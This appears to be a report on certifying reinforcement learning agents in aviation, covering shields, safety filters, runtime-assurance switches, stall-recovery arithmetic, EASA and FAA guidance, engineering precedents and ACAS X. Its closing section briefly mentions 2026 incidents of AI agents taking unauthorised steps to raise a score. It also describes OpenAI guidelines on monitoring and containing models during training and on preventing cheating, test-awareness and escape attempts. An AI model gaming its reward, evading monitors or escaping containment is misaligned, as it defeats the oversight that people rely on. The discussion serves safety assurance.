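At each time step, a *shield* predicts where each of the agent's possible actions would lead and removes the unsafe ones. The agent then chooses from the rest. A *safety filter* lets the agent choose first and replaces the action if it is unsafe. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of filter. One hands control to a backup controller, and the other makes the smallest change to the agent's action that keeps the system safe.

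Both need more than a list of forbidden states, because they must also keep the agent out of irrecoverable states, from which a violation is bound to follow. The engineer must therefore define a smaller set of states in which a safe action is always available, and keep the agent inside it. Hamilton and colleagues note that this set is difficult to define without being too cautious. An overcautious set tends to exclude states with thin safety margins, which include many temporarily bad states.

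Taye, Valenti and colleagues, in *Safe and Scalable Real-Time Trajectory Planning Framework for Urban Air Mobility*, tested a shield on simulated air taxis. Up to 32 aircraft flew across an area with a 15-kilometre radius, all by way of the centre. Each aircraft calculated the values of its possible next states as it flew, so this was a planner using a Markov decision process and not a trained policy. The shield removed any action that would take an aircraft into the region another aircraft might reach. In a separate version, the researchers used reward shaping, which changes the planner's rewards instead of blocking its actions. They counted a near mid-air collision when two aircraft came within 152 metres horizontally and 30 metres vertically. These are the averages over 25 runs:

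| Aircraft | No safeguard | Shield | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.36 | 1.40 | 0.24 |
| 32 | 9.96 | 2.61 | 1.48 |

The paper's abstract gives reductions of up to 78.71% for the shield and 85.14% for reward shaping. The averages for 32 aircraft match the reward-shaping figure but give only 73.8% for the shield. With 16 aircraft, the shield didn't help. Results varied widely between runs, and even the better method left more than one near collision per run in the busiest case.

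When the shield removed every action, Taye and colleagues gave the aircraft emergency actions, with bank and climb or descent angles of 30° to 70° instead of the usual maximum of 20°. This happened about once in eight runs with 32 aircraft. They describe the emergency actions as safe but uncomfortable. However, a level turn at a 70° bank subjects the passengers to 2.9 g and raises the stall speed by about 70%, and the simulation's flight model doesn't include stalls. On a real aircraft, an emergency action could replace one bad state with another by causing a stall.

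### Carrying a proof over to the learned policy

A shield is only as good as its prediction of which actions are safe. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, take that prediction from a mathematical proof. Their method, *justified speculative control*, starts with a model of the system and a computer-checked proof that a range of actions keeps the model safe. Software then derives two checks from the proof. At each step, the system works as follows:

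1. The first check compares the last movement with the model's equations.
2. If they agree, the second check limits the agent to actions that the proof covers.
3. If they disagree, the agent may take any action, because the proof no longer applies.

Fulton and Platzer prove that an agent learning this way never enters an unsafe state as long as the model is accurate. The guarantee also covers the finished policy if the engineers supply a fallback policy they know is safe.

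One test of the method used a simulated car following another. The proof allows the car to close the gap only if it would still have room to avoid a collision after one more control cycle. Driving close behind another car leaves a smaller safety margin, so this rule permits a temporarily bad state as long as there is a proven way out of it. A proof that classed a small gap as unsafe would forbid this.

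After 100,000 training steps, the safe policy crashed from none of 12,848 starting positions, whereas ordinary Q-learning crashed from 10,492. But the safe policy fell too far behind the other car from 12,375 positions and followed it properly from only 473, compared with 72 for ordinary Q-learning. According to the paper's text, the method reduced the number of cases where the car fell behind, but the reported results show about five times as many as with ordinary Q-learning. The crash figures support the theorem, but they are weak evidence of how the method would compare with a competent policy, because ordinary Q-learning crashed 82% of the time.

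In another test, the cars had a 5% chance at each step of ending up 2 units closer together than the model predicted. The protected policy crashed from at most 7 positions, against more than 10,000 for ordinary Q-learning. At a 50% chance, it crashed from 41. A version that rewarded the agent for returning to conditions that matched the model crashed from 34.

The third step would be a problem in an aircraft. Airflow is hard to model in a stall, so the first check could fail halfway through a recovery, and the agent could then take any action again, including the dangerous ones. An agent in unfamiliar conditions may need an action that the proof didn't cover, but nothing guarantees that it will choose a good one.

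### Predicting a violation

Some monitors only give a warning. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier proposal for a module that alerts a person when an agent controlling an aircraft's path is about to do something unsafe. Whether such a warning helps depends on how early it comes and how often it is wrong.

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) measured both in *SMARLA*. Their monitor groups together states in which the agent's Q-values (its estimates of the return from each action) are similar. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then estimates the chance of a violation from the groups the agent has visited so far. The monitor warns when the upper end of this estimate's 95% confidence interval reaches 50%.

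One test used the mountain car, which has to reverse up the opposite slope to reach its goal. The researchers counted it as a violation if the car reversed past the left edge of the track. An alarm that went off whenever the car moved away from the goal would have been useless, because successful runs need the same movement. The other tests were balancing a pole on a cart without running off the track, and driving on a motorway without a collision. Each had 1,000 test runs:

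| Task | Violations predicted | Average time of warning | Average steps left | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 132 of 132 | Step 21 | 74 | 2 |
| Pole on a cart | 99 of 99 | Step 41 | 104 | 11 |
| Motorway driving | 40 of 59 | Step 4 | 3 | 46 |

In the mountain-car test, the monitor could nearly always distinguish a useful reversal from a dangerous one, which is encouraging for agents that enter temporarily bad states. On the motorway, it missed about a third of the collisions, and its false alarms outnumbered the collisions it predicted. Zolfagharian and colleagues also let every run continue to the end, so the tests don't show whether acting on the warnings could have prevented a violation.

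Relying on Q-values has a further weakness, because if an agent overestimates what lies beyond a hazard, its values there may look the same as those for a sound detour. The monitor learns from how past runs ended, which helps if the training runs included that mistake. It ignores any group of states it has not encountered before. The researchers also considered stopping the agent in such cases, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

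### Switching to a trusted controller

A third design runs two controllers side by side. The learned policy flies the aircraft most of the time, and a switch hands control to a simpler, trusted controller when necessary, though deciding when to switch is the hard part.

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows why with two small examples. Both have a starting state, a middle state and an unsafe state. The trusted controller stays in the starting state, and the untrusted one moves to the middle. In the first example, both controllers go from the middle to the unsafe state. A switch that only checks whether the next state is safe will allow the move to the middle, after which neither controller can avoid the unsafe state. Checking more steps ahead doesn't solve the problem, because the path from the middle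 to the unsafe state could always be longer than the number of steps checked.

The usual solution is to allow only states from which the trusted controller can stay safe indefinitely. In the second example, the untrusted controller can return from the middle to the start, but the trusted one still goes from the middle to the unsafe state. A switch that follows this rule therefore never lets the untrusted controller act. If using that controller earns 1 point per step and the discount factor is 0.95, this switch earns nothing, whereas one that always lets the untrusted controller act earns 20 and is just as safe. The example illustrates the difficulty with temporary bad states. Only the untrusted controller can get out of the middle state, so handing control to the trusted one there would cause the accident that the handover was meant to prevent.

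Miller and colleagues trained the switch itself by reinforcement learning. It earned a point for each step under the untrusted controller and received a penalty for a violation. The penalty was large enough that the best switching policy never commits a violation if a safe policy exists. With a discount factor of 0.995 and episodes of 400 steps, their formula gives a penalty of nearly 1,500 points.

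In a simulation of an aircraft following another among buildings, the trained switch used the untrusted controller 86% to 89% of the time, compared with 65% to 66% for two switches that looked ahead. None of the three caused a collision in this scenario, but in some car-following tests the lookahead switches allowed violations and the trained one didn't. The trained switch did worse when the researchers added an obstacle to a simpler two-vehicle task. It used the untrusted controller only about half the time, compared with more than three-quarters for the better lookahead switch.

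These results have limited bearing on learned policies because the untrusted controllers in the study were conventional. The penalty also guarantees safety only for the best possible switch, which a trained neural network may not be. An applicant who used this method would have to certify both the learned policy and the learned switch.

### Interrupting a stall recovery

Suppose an aircraft that stalls at 100 knots in steady flight has slowed to exactly that speed. The agent lowers the nose into a 15° descent, and the aircraft gains 5 knots per second. After four seconds, it has reached 120 knots and lost about 195 feet. The agent then raises the nose, pulling 1.44 g. Stall speed rises with the square root of the load, so during this pull the aircraft needs

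100 × √1.44 = 120 knots

which it has just reached. It levels off after another 95 feet, having lost about 290 in total. These are simplified figures that leave out the time it takes to lower the nose.

If the safeguard treats descent as unsafe and intervenes as soon as the aircraft starts to descend, it prevents the agent from lowering the nose. The aircraft then stalls and loses height anyway.

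If it acts halfway, after two seconds, the aircraft is flying at 110 knots and has lost about 93 feet. Suppose the backup is a simple controller that always pulls 1.44 g to level off. The aircraft is 10 knots too slow for that, so it stalls again. If the second stall slows it back to 100 knots, it needs another 290 feet to recover. The total loss is then about 380 feet plus whatever it loses in the second stall, so it would have been better to let the agent finish.

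A backup designed for this situation could take over at the same moment without harm. At 110 knots, the aircraft can pull at most 1.21 g without stalling, and at that load it would level off after descending another 160 feet. It would lose about 250 feet in total, slightly less than in the agent's recovery, but would end up 10 knots slower. So whether an interruption is dangerous depends on the backup as well as when the interruption happens.

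If the certifier accepts the descent as a declared state, the safeguard can leave the agent alone within declared limits, say ten seconds and 500 feet. But the agent might use all 500 feet and still not have recovered. At about 50 feet per second, a one-second delay in handing over costs another 50 feet, and the backup may need a full recovery of its own:

500 + 50 + 290 = 840 feet

An aircraft at 700 feet therefore has enough height for the agent's normal recovery, but not for a failed attempt followed by the backup's recovery. If the aircraft is already about to stall, the safeguard should still let the agent lower the nose, since every alternative is worse. If the agent is slowing down by choice, the safeguard should step in before the aircraft is close to stalling.

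False alarms can also cause crashes. Suppose the monitor interrupts 1 in 500 sound recoveries, roughly the false-alarm rate in the mountain-car test, and the agent fails to recover from 1 in 10,000 entries. The monitor would interrupt about 20 sound recoveries for every real failure. If more than 1 in 20 of those interruptions led to a crash, the monitor would cause more crashes than it prevented, even if it caught every real failure and the backup saved the aircraft each time.

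A more capable backup could be a learned policy, like the recovery agents that Demir et al. and Sayyed et al. described in 2026. However, Demir et al.'s agent sometimes flies upside down on the way to level flight, and Sayyed et al.'s does not account for altitude. The applicant would also have to declare the backup's temporary bad states.

### Do agents come to rely on the safeguard?

When a filter replaces a dangerous action that an agent proposes during training, the agent may still receive the reward for the safe result. If the learning algorithm credits that reward to the proposed action, training does little to discourage the agent from proposing it again. Designers can penalize the agent each time the filter intervenes, or tell the agent which action the filter used instead.

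Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents to compare several kinds of safeguard under two learning algorithms, using ten random seeds for each combination. They tested the agents with the safeguard on and off, and concluded that training with a safeguard always carries a risk that the agent will come to depend on it. They also found that a well-designed reward is essential even with a safeguard. When they tried to reproduce earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning using fair comparisons, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

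*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) acknowledges that an agent may perform poorly without its filter, but doesn't consider this a problem if the filter stays on after the agent is deployed. Oh and colleagues proved in 2025 that a filter needn't reduce long-run performance. Their proof also assumes that the filter stays on, although their agent has no information during training that the filter is there.

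Relying on a safety filter is reasonable for a delivery robot that can stop when the filter fails. For an airliner, it would conflict with the FAA's principle that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, because an agent that depends on the filter could crash as soon as it broke. If the filter always got the agent out of bad states, the agent may never have learned to leave them itself. An applicant should test the agent with and without the filter, and report which bad states it enters in each case. If the agent is dangerous without the filter, the filter must be at least as reliable as the agent would otherwise need to be.

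### What the contingency plan should contain

The Delft researchers' proposal would require a contingency plan for level A applications. Bragg and Habli's safety argument offers a useful structure for one. They would have the developer show that the system operates safely, that it can change its behaviour safely, and, if it can't, that it can move safely to a fail-safe state. The developer needs evidence that the move itself is safe, separate from evidence that the fail-safe state is safe. Their example is a car that keeps control until its speed or surroundings make it safe to hand over to the driver.

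For the stall recovery, the plan should cover the following:

- **When to intervene.** The applicant should state the limits on time, speed and lost height, and which sensors measure them. Ice on the wings could raise the stall speed from 100 knots to 115, and a 1.44 g pull would then need 138 knots instead of 120. A monitor that only compares airspeed with the normal stall speed would miss this, so it should also measure the angle of attack.
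- **When not to intervene.** The plan should identify the parts of the manoeuvre where finishing is safer than stopping, and prevent the automatic switch from acting there unless the agent has clearly failed.
- **What takes over.** The applicant should show that the backup can recover from anywhere in the declared region and just beyond its limits. Tests that start in level flight don't show this. The backup should also share as few sensors and assumptions with the agent as possible, since the fault that defeats one could otherwise defeat both.
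- **How control returns.** If the agent resumes control as soon as the aircraft reaches a safe speed, it may slow down and enter the same state again. The plan could require a minimum time in normal flight first, or leave the agent off until the aircraft lands.
- **What the crew does.** If the backup also fails, the pilots need to know the aircraft's speed, how much height remains, and whether to keep the nose down. A warning that only says the automatic system has disconnected would tempt them to pull up.

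## What regulators and standards ask today

By late 2026, no aviation authority had binding rules written for reinforcement learning. Ribeiro and colleagues propose that applicants declare temporary bad states in advance, but applicants had no legal duty to do so, although they still had to meet the ordinary safety rules for aircraft. European officials have come closest to writing rules for reinforcement learning, but they started with other forms of machine learning.

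### European aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes its expectations for machine learning in a series of concept papers. It released Issue 02 on 6 March 2024 (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). EASA doesn't regard Issue 02 as definitive guidance, but applicants can use it to prepare, and the agency can refer to it when setting conditions for an individual certification project.

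Issue 02 describes reinforcement learning briefly and leaves the rest to a later update. Most of its objectives concern *supervised learning*, where a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer, and a smaller set concerns *unsupervised learning*, where the examples have no labels. Neither method rewards a model for entering a bad state now to reach a better one later, though a model can copy such behaviour from its examples.

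The paper also limits how critical a learned component may be. Aviation engineers give each piece of software or hardware an assurance level, with A the most demanding. EASA said that it would at first accept supervised learning in aircraft only at level C or below, and unsupervised learning only at level D. A stall-recovery agent would probably need level A or B, so EASA would have rejected it even if its designers had used supervised learning. The Delft researchers' levels also run from D to A, but they describe a whole application rather than the items inside it.

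Two of EASA's existing concepts are relevant to temporary bad states, but neither fully covers them. The first is the operational design domain, the conditions in which a learned component is meant to work. A stall-recovery agent has to work below the stall speed, so its domain must include those speeds. But the domain doesn't specify whether the agent may slow the aircraft down to reach them, so a certifier who read only the domain couldn't tell whether the agent just recovers from stalls or also causes them.

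The other idea is human override. At EASA's Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. In the previous section's stall example, a takeover two seconds into the recovery caused a second stall because the backup pulled up too hard. A Level 2 applicant would need to show that a pilot can safely take over throughout the manoeuvre, or explain what the pilot should do when the usual response is dangerous.

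#### From guidance to rules

EASA began to turn this guidance into rules in November 2025 with a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works alongside them, according to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). It includes supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA will add reinforcement learning later, along with knowledge-based, hybrid and generative systems, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

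EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. According to the EASA document that defines the task, the work may affect rules on aircrew, air traffic controllers, aerodromes and drone airspace, among others. The proposal would extend the framework to more activities, but wouldn't by itself bring in reinforcement learning.

The concept papers have moved faster. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that act with no person present. EASA had deferred reinforcement learning in 2024. Comments on the draft were due by 12 August. The draft guidance is not binding, and EASA would have to incorporate it into its rules separately.

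### The FAA and the industry standard

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan for developing methods and contains no requirements for applicants. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The FAA intends to proceed in small steps, starting with uses where a failure would do little harm.

In the meantime, the agency deals with new technology project by project. When existing rules don't cover a proposal well, the agency and the applicant can record the problem and an agreed way to resolve it in an *issue paper*. An FAA engineer could use one to ask an applicant to declare temporary bad states, without waiting for a new regulation. But the request would apply only to that project, and the next applicant might never learn of it.

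Both authorities also rely on standards written by industry. SAE International, an engineering body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, have a joint working group on machine learning. Its planned standard, ARP6983/ED-324, sets out a development process for aircraft and air traffic systems that contain learned components. EASA listed the work as unfinished in March 2024, and the target date has slipped more than once. The group chose to cover supervised learning first, with models that stop learning before they enter service, so even a finished first edition would leave out reinforcement learning.

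| Document | Status | Position on reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, March 2024 | Deferred |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules, November 2025 | Deferred |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance, June 2026 | Included |
| FAA roadmap | Plan, 2024 | No requirements for any method |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Industry standard, unfinished in March 2024 | Outside the planned first edition |

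An applicant could still learn a good deal from these documents about data, testing and human oversight. But unlike supervised learning, reinforcement learning usually gives a certifier no right answer to compare with each output, so someone has to judge a whole sequence of actions.

### Machines that keep learning

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) sets binding requirements that could apply to some reinforcement learners. It covers factory robots and similar equipment but not aircraft, and applies from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive that didn't address machines whose behaviour changes through learning.

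The regulation refers to "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". If a machine with such behaviour is designed to operate with some autonomy, the manufacturer has to do the following:

- assess hazards that it can foresee from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour
- prevent the machine from acting outside its defined task and movement space
- make it possible to correct the machine at all times, to keep it safe
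- record data on the safety-related decisions of software that performs a safety function, and keep the data for a year

When a machine-learning component with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, the manufacturer also needs an independent body to take part in the assessment.

If a company sold a factory version of the York delivery vehicle that kept learning after the sale, a fence around its working area would help to satisfy the second requirement. But the unsafe zones are inside the fence, so the vehicle could still learn to cut through them. The first requirement is more useful. A manufacturer that knows the vehicle is rewarded for fast deliveries can foresee that the vehicle may discover a shortcut through those zones, and should assess that hazard before the sale. The manufacturer would still have to work out for itself how long the vehicle may stay in a zone, and the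 regulation doesn't require it to publish that limit.

The regulation is less clear about frozen policies, which develop through trial and error but stop learning before the sale. A manufacturer might argue that these requirements don't apply to such a policy because it no longer evolves. Under that reading, the general duty to assess a machine's hazards would still apply, but these requirements would not, even though a frozen policy can still enter the temporary bad states it learned to enter during training.

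### Short exposures that engineers already accept

Certifiers have long allowed equipment to exceed its normal limits for a short time. The rules for engines, cars and power grids all set a time limit, and those for engines and grids also state how far the equipment may go beyond its normal limits.

#### Engines

US aviation regulations define a *maximum engine overtorque* for certain turboprop and helicopter engines. It is the highest torque that the power turbine can inadvertently reach, for up to 20 seconds, without the operator having to remove the engine from service or do any maintenance beyond fixing the cause. To get approval for such a limit, a manufacturer must run the engine, or the relevant parts, at that torque for a total of 15 minutes, equivalent to 45 excursions of 20 seconds each. Engineers then inspect the parts.

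The test is a good model for evidence because it goes well beyond a single permitted excursion. However, the definition covers only inadvertent events, and a pilot can't plan to use the extra torque, so it doesn't fit an agent that enters a temporary bad state because its policy favours doing so.

A different helicopter rating does cover deliberate use. If one engine of a multi-engine helicopter fails, the pilot may need more power from the others than they can safely give for long. Manufacturers can obtain a *30-second one-engine-inoperative rating*, which lets the pilot use that power up to three times in one flight, for no more than 30 seconds each time. Mechanics must inspect the engine afterwards and do the prescribed maintenance.

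This rating is probably the closest existing precedent for a declared temporary bad state. Running an engine this hard can damage it, but losing height over a city after one engine fails is worse. A pilot can use the power to continue a flight after an engine failure, but not to save time. The rating specifies the reason for use, how far and for how long the engine can exceed its normal limits, the number of uses, and what has to happen afterwards.

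The Delft proposal has no equivalent of the last two items. A declaration for a stall-recovery agent could adopt both, for instance by allowing two automatic recoveries per flight and requiring an inspection before the next flight. The limit on repeats would also rule out an agent that keeps recovering and stalling again without exceeding an eight-second limit.

The precedent also has limits. Engineers know which parts wear when an engine runs too hot or too fast, and they can inspect them. The danger of flying slowly near the ground depends on gusts, terrain and other aircraft, and leaves no worn part to inspect. A certifier can therefore learn much more about the next engine from one successful test than about the next recovery from one successful recovery.

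#### Road vehicles

The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 uses the *fault-tolerant time interval*. This is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The car has to detect the fault and respond before that time runs out:

detection time + reaction time ≤ fault-tolerant time interval

Suppose a steering fault accelerates a car sideways at 2 metres per second squared, and the car has 1 metre of free space beside it. It would cross that space in one second. If the monitor takes 0.2 seconds to detect the fault and another 0.3 to switch off the steering motor, the motor is off in half that time, and the car has moved 25 centimetres.

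But the car is still drifting sideways at 1 metre per second and will run out of space in 0.75 seconds unless someone steers it back. Removing the cause of a bad state and getting out of it can be separate tasks, and a time limit for a temporary bad state should cover both.

Engineers derive the interval from the physics of the hazard, and the same reasoning is useful for checking an agent's declared limits. If an applicant declares that its agent will spend at most eight seconds in a stall, the certifier can ask why eight seconds is safe and not just typical of the test results. The applicant might answer that the aircraft has 1,000 feet to spare and loses no more than 100 feet per second.

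ISO 26262 starts timing when a fault occurs, but an agent that slows an aircraft down on purpose has no fault, so a monitor that looks for broken components would never start timing. ISO 21448 covers road vehicles that become dangerous while working as designed, for example because a sensor can't cope with the conditions. A bad state chosen by the policy fits better there, but ISO 21448 doesn't give a standard number of seconds for it.

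#### Power grids

When lightning strikes a transmission line, the voltage nearby can collapse for a fraction of a second until switches isolate the fault. A wind farm that disconnected at every dip would protect its own equipment but deprive the grid of power just when supply was short. If many plants disconnected at once, a brief dip could become a blackout.

EU connection rules for generators (Regulation 2016/631) require larger plants to stay connected through a defined voltage dip. For medium-sized wind and solar plants, national grid operators choose a curve of voltage over time within set ranges. The curve falls to between 5% and 15% of normal voltage, usually for about 0.15 seconds, and returns to 85% within 1.5 to 3 seconds. The plant must stay connected while the voltage is above the curve, but may disconnect if it falls below.

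For example, a curve might stay at 15% of normal voltage for the first 0.15 seconds and then rise in a straight line to 85% at 1.5 seconds. It would reach 50% just over 0.8 seconds after the fault. At that moment, a plant must stay connected if the voltage is 60% but may disconnect if it is 40%.

Disconnecting too early can cause a large loss of power, as happened in California in August 2016. A wildfire caused faults on transmission lines, and about 1,200 megawatts of solar power dropped out, although the lines' protection worked normally. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards there, found that some of the equipment had wrongly detected a fall in frequency during the disturbance and some had stopped feeding the grid because the voltage was low.

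This precedent is the most useful of the three for designing a runtime monitor. It requires staying in the bad state for a time, because leaving early causes more harm. It also calls for steady progress, which a simple time limit doesn't.

In the stall recovery described earlier, the aircraft starts at 100 knots and gains 5 knots per second. If the monitor lets a failed attempt use its full limit of 500 feet, the aircraft needs about 840 feet in all. A recovery curve could instead require 105 knots after two seconds and 115 after four. If the nose went down but the speed stayed at 100, the monitor would detect the failure after two seconds and about 90 feet. With a one-second handover and a full recovery by the backup, the total would be about 420 feet.

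The grid curve is also a limited precedent because the wind farm doesn't cause the dip or gain from it, so nobody has to ask whether the dip was worthwhile. A curve can show that an agent is leaving a bad state on schedule, but it can't show whether the agent had a good reason to enter it.

### ACAS X: an optimised policy that aviation accepted

Aviation authorities have accepted a collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xa, that chooses its actions by maximising expected value. It is the airliner version of the ACAS X family and a successor to TCAS II. When another aircraft comes dangerously close, it tells the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed.

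TCAS II follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. For ACAS X, engineers described the encounter as a Markov decision process and had a computer work out the best advisory in each state, as Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos explain in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012). The state includes the two aircraft's relative altitude, their vertical speeds, the time until they lose horizontal separation and the current advisory. The model assigns a large penalty to a near collision and smaller penalties to alerting the pilots, strengthening an advisory or reversing it. The computer works backwards from the closest approach, using the same kind of equation as in the three-step crossing, and stores the results in a table.

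#### Crossing the other aircraft's altitude

Sometimes the best way for an aircraft to avoid another is to climb or descend through the other's altitude. At that moment they have no vertical separation and only horizontal distance keeps them apart, which most people would consider a temporarily bad state.

Suppose another aircraft is 300 feet below and climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, and the two will pass in 20 seconds. The pilots take five seconds to respond, and then climb or descend at the same rate. The vertical separation when the aircraft pass depends on whether the other one keeps climbing:

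| Pilots' response | Other aircraft keeps climbing | Other aircraft levels off at once |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | 175 feet | 675 feet |
| Stay level | 200 feet | 300 feet |
| Descend | 575 feet | 75 feet |

If the other aircraft keeps climbing, descending through its altitude is by far the safest choice. If it levels off, the same descent leaves only 75 feet between them, while doing nothing would have left 300. The best advisory therefore depends on how likely the other aircraft is to level off.

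TCAS II avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if the alternative gives enough separation (at least 300 feet, and more at high altitude). In this example, climbing gives only 175 feet if the other aircraft continues, so a crossing would be allowed. ACAS X chooses using probabilities and numerical penalties, and it can still choose a crossing when the expected benefit is large enough. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how designers repeatedly adjusted these penalties to balance safety against advisories that pilots and controllers find disruptive.

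TCAS II also tells the crew when a manoeuvre will take the aircraft through the other aircraft's altitude, by announcing "Climb, crossing climb" or "Descend, crossing descend". ACAS Xa gives its advisories to pilots in much the same form. The announcement declares the bad state in real time to the people who might otherwise interrupt the manoeuvre. A learned stall-recovery agent could similarly announce that it is about to descend and how much height it expects to lose.

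#### Counting the collisions that the system causes

Engineers judge collision-avoidance systems by the *risk ratio*:

risk ratio = near collisions with the system / near collisions without it

They also divide the risk ratio into an unresolved part and an *induced* part. Suppose 1,000 simulated encounters end in a near collision when neither aircraft has a system. With the system, 40 of them still do, and 10 other encounters that would have ended safely now end in a near collision. The risk ratio is 50/1,000, or 0.05, of which 0.04 is unresolved and 0.01 is induced.

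Standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization limit the overall ratio to 0.18 for the design of the collision-avoidance logic when the other aircraft has a transponder but no collision-avoidance system. The standards allow a system to cause some near collisions, as long as it prevents many more.

A certifier would want the induced figure for a temporary bad state. If an agent prevents many accidents, the overall accident rate may fall even though the agent causes others by entering a bad state unnecessarily. An applicant could calculate the same two figures by simulating each encounter with and without the manoeuvre, using the same starting position and gusts in both runs. Neither figure shows who suffers the induced accidents.

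#### The evidence, and how a neural policy differs

Engineers built statistical models of aircraft encounters from radar recordings and used them to simulate millions of encounters. They also ran flight tests and used stress tests to search for rare failures. In 2018, the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published a joint performance standard for ACAS Xa.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) also used mathematical proof. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, they worked out the conditions under which an advisory is safe and compared them with a development version of the table. In some states, the table's advisory conflicted with their safety theorem. The optimisation had minimised an expected cost, which allows a poor result in an unlikely case if the average improves, so these conflicts were not optimisation mistakes in the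 ordinary sense.

ACAS X shows that a policy isn't unacceptable just because it came from maximising a return. But it had several advantages over a learned neural policy:

- Its designers wrote down the transition probabilities, so critics could dispute them. Many reinforcement learners never have such a model.
- The computer found the best policy for that model, apart from rounding between table entries. A learner may have missed a better policy or overestimated a detour.
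- The table has a handful of state variables and a short list of advisories, and anyone with a copy can look up what it recommends.
- In the airliner version, pilots receive advice and fly the manoeuvre themselves.

The boundary isn't entirely sharp. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to imitate a very large table, which cut the storage needed by a factor of about 1,000 and performed very similarly in simulation. Engineers could still compare the network's answers with the table's. A network that learned to fly by trial and error has no such table, so a certifier who doubts one of its detours needs another way to check whether it is right.

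### Safety cases for training

All the rules so far concern equipment about to enter service. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed something similar for an earlier stage, the training of its most capable language models. The 2026 incidents, in which agents took unauthorised steps while pursuing a score, gave certifiers good reason not to assume that training itself was harmless.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for decades. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, states that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires for this documentation to amount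 to a safety case, but acknowledges that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

Under the guidelines, developers should find and repair training tasks that reward cheating, keep the model inside secure test environments, and watch its actions during training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognise that someone is testing them, and set thresholds that would block further progress. The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning runs, not to later use of the model inside or outside the company.

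*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the review process more fully. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The company also needs a plan to halt all affected runs as soon as a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case.

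This goes further than the Delft proposal in some respects. Ribeiro and colleagues don't ask for a dissenting report or say what should happen when new evidence undermines a declaration. Both would be easy to add. An independent engineer could try to find an undeclared bad state before the applicant submits its evidence, and the applicant could agree beforehand to ground the system if such a state appeared in service.

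The two proposals differ, though, in what developers would declare in advance. The Delft researchers want to know which bad states the finished policy will enter. OpenAI's guidelines focus on what will contain and detect bad behaviour, whatever form it takes. This is partly because the policy that a training run will produce doesn't exist yet before the run continues. Nobody can map its actions at that point, but the developers can at least describe the containment and monitoring around it.

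The guidelines also don't set out a permitted excursion like the 30-second engine rating. They treat an agent's attempt to escape its test environment or cheat on a task as something to prevent, which is sensible when the harm would fall on outsiders. A limit on size and duration would be of little use in such cases, because breaking into a stranger's computer is unacceptable even for 30 seconds.

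A training run can also usually stop safely, unlike an aircraft in flight, so an automatic pause after an unanswered alert is a reasonable default. The pause offers less protection if the agent has already reached an outside system, because stopping the run doesn't undo what the agent did there.

The largest difference from aviation is that, under OpenAI's guidelines, the applicant and the certifier work for the same company. Vetoes, auditors and an internal oversight committee make the review more independent, but an executive who stops a run also delays the company's own product, a conflict of interest that an aviation certifier doesn't have.

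OpenAI has since described the practice as partly in place. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage of development to the next. On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported a wider proposal from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They want every company to show it has adequate safeguards before its models pass a defined level of capability.

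The proposal would base the levels mainly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. A company could use such a threshold to decide when to produce a safety case, but two models with the same perplexity may behave very differently once training has rewarded them for different things. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories would find it hard to compare their figures. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.
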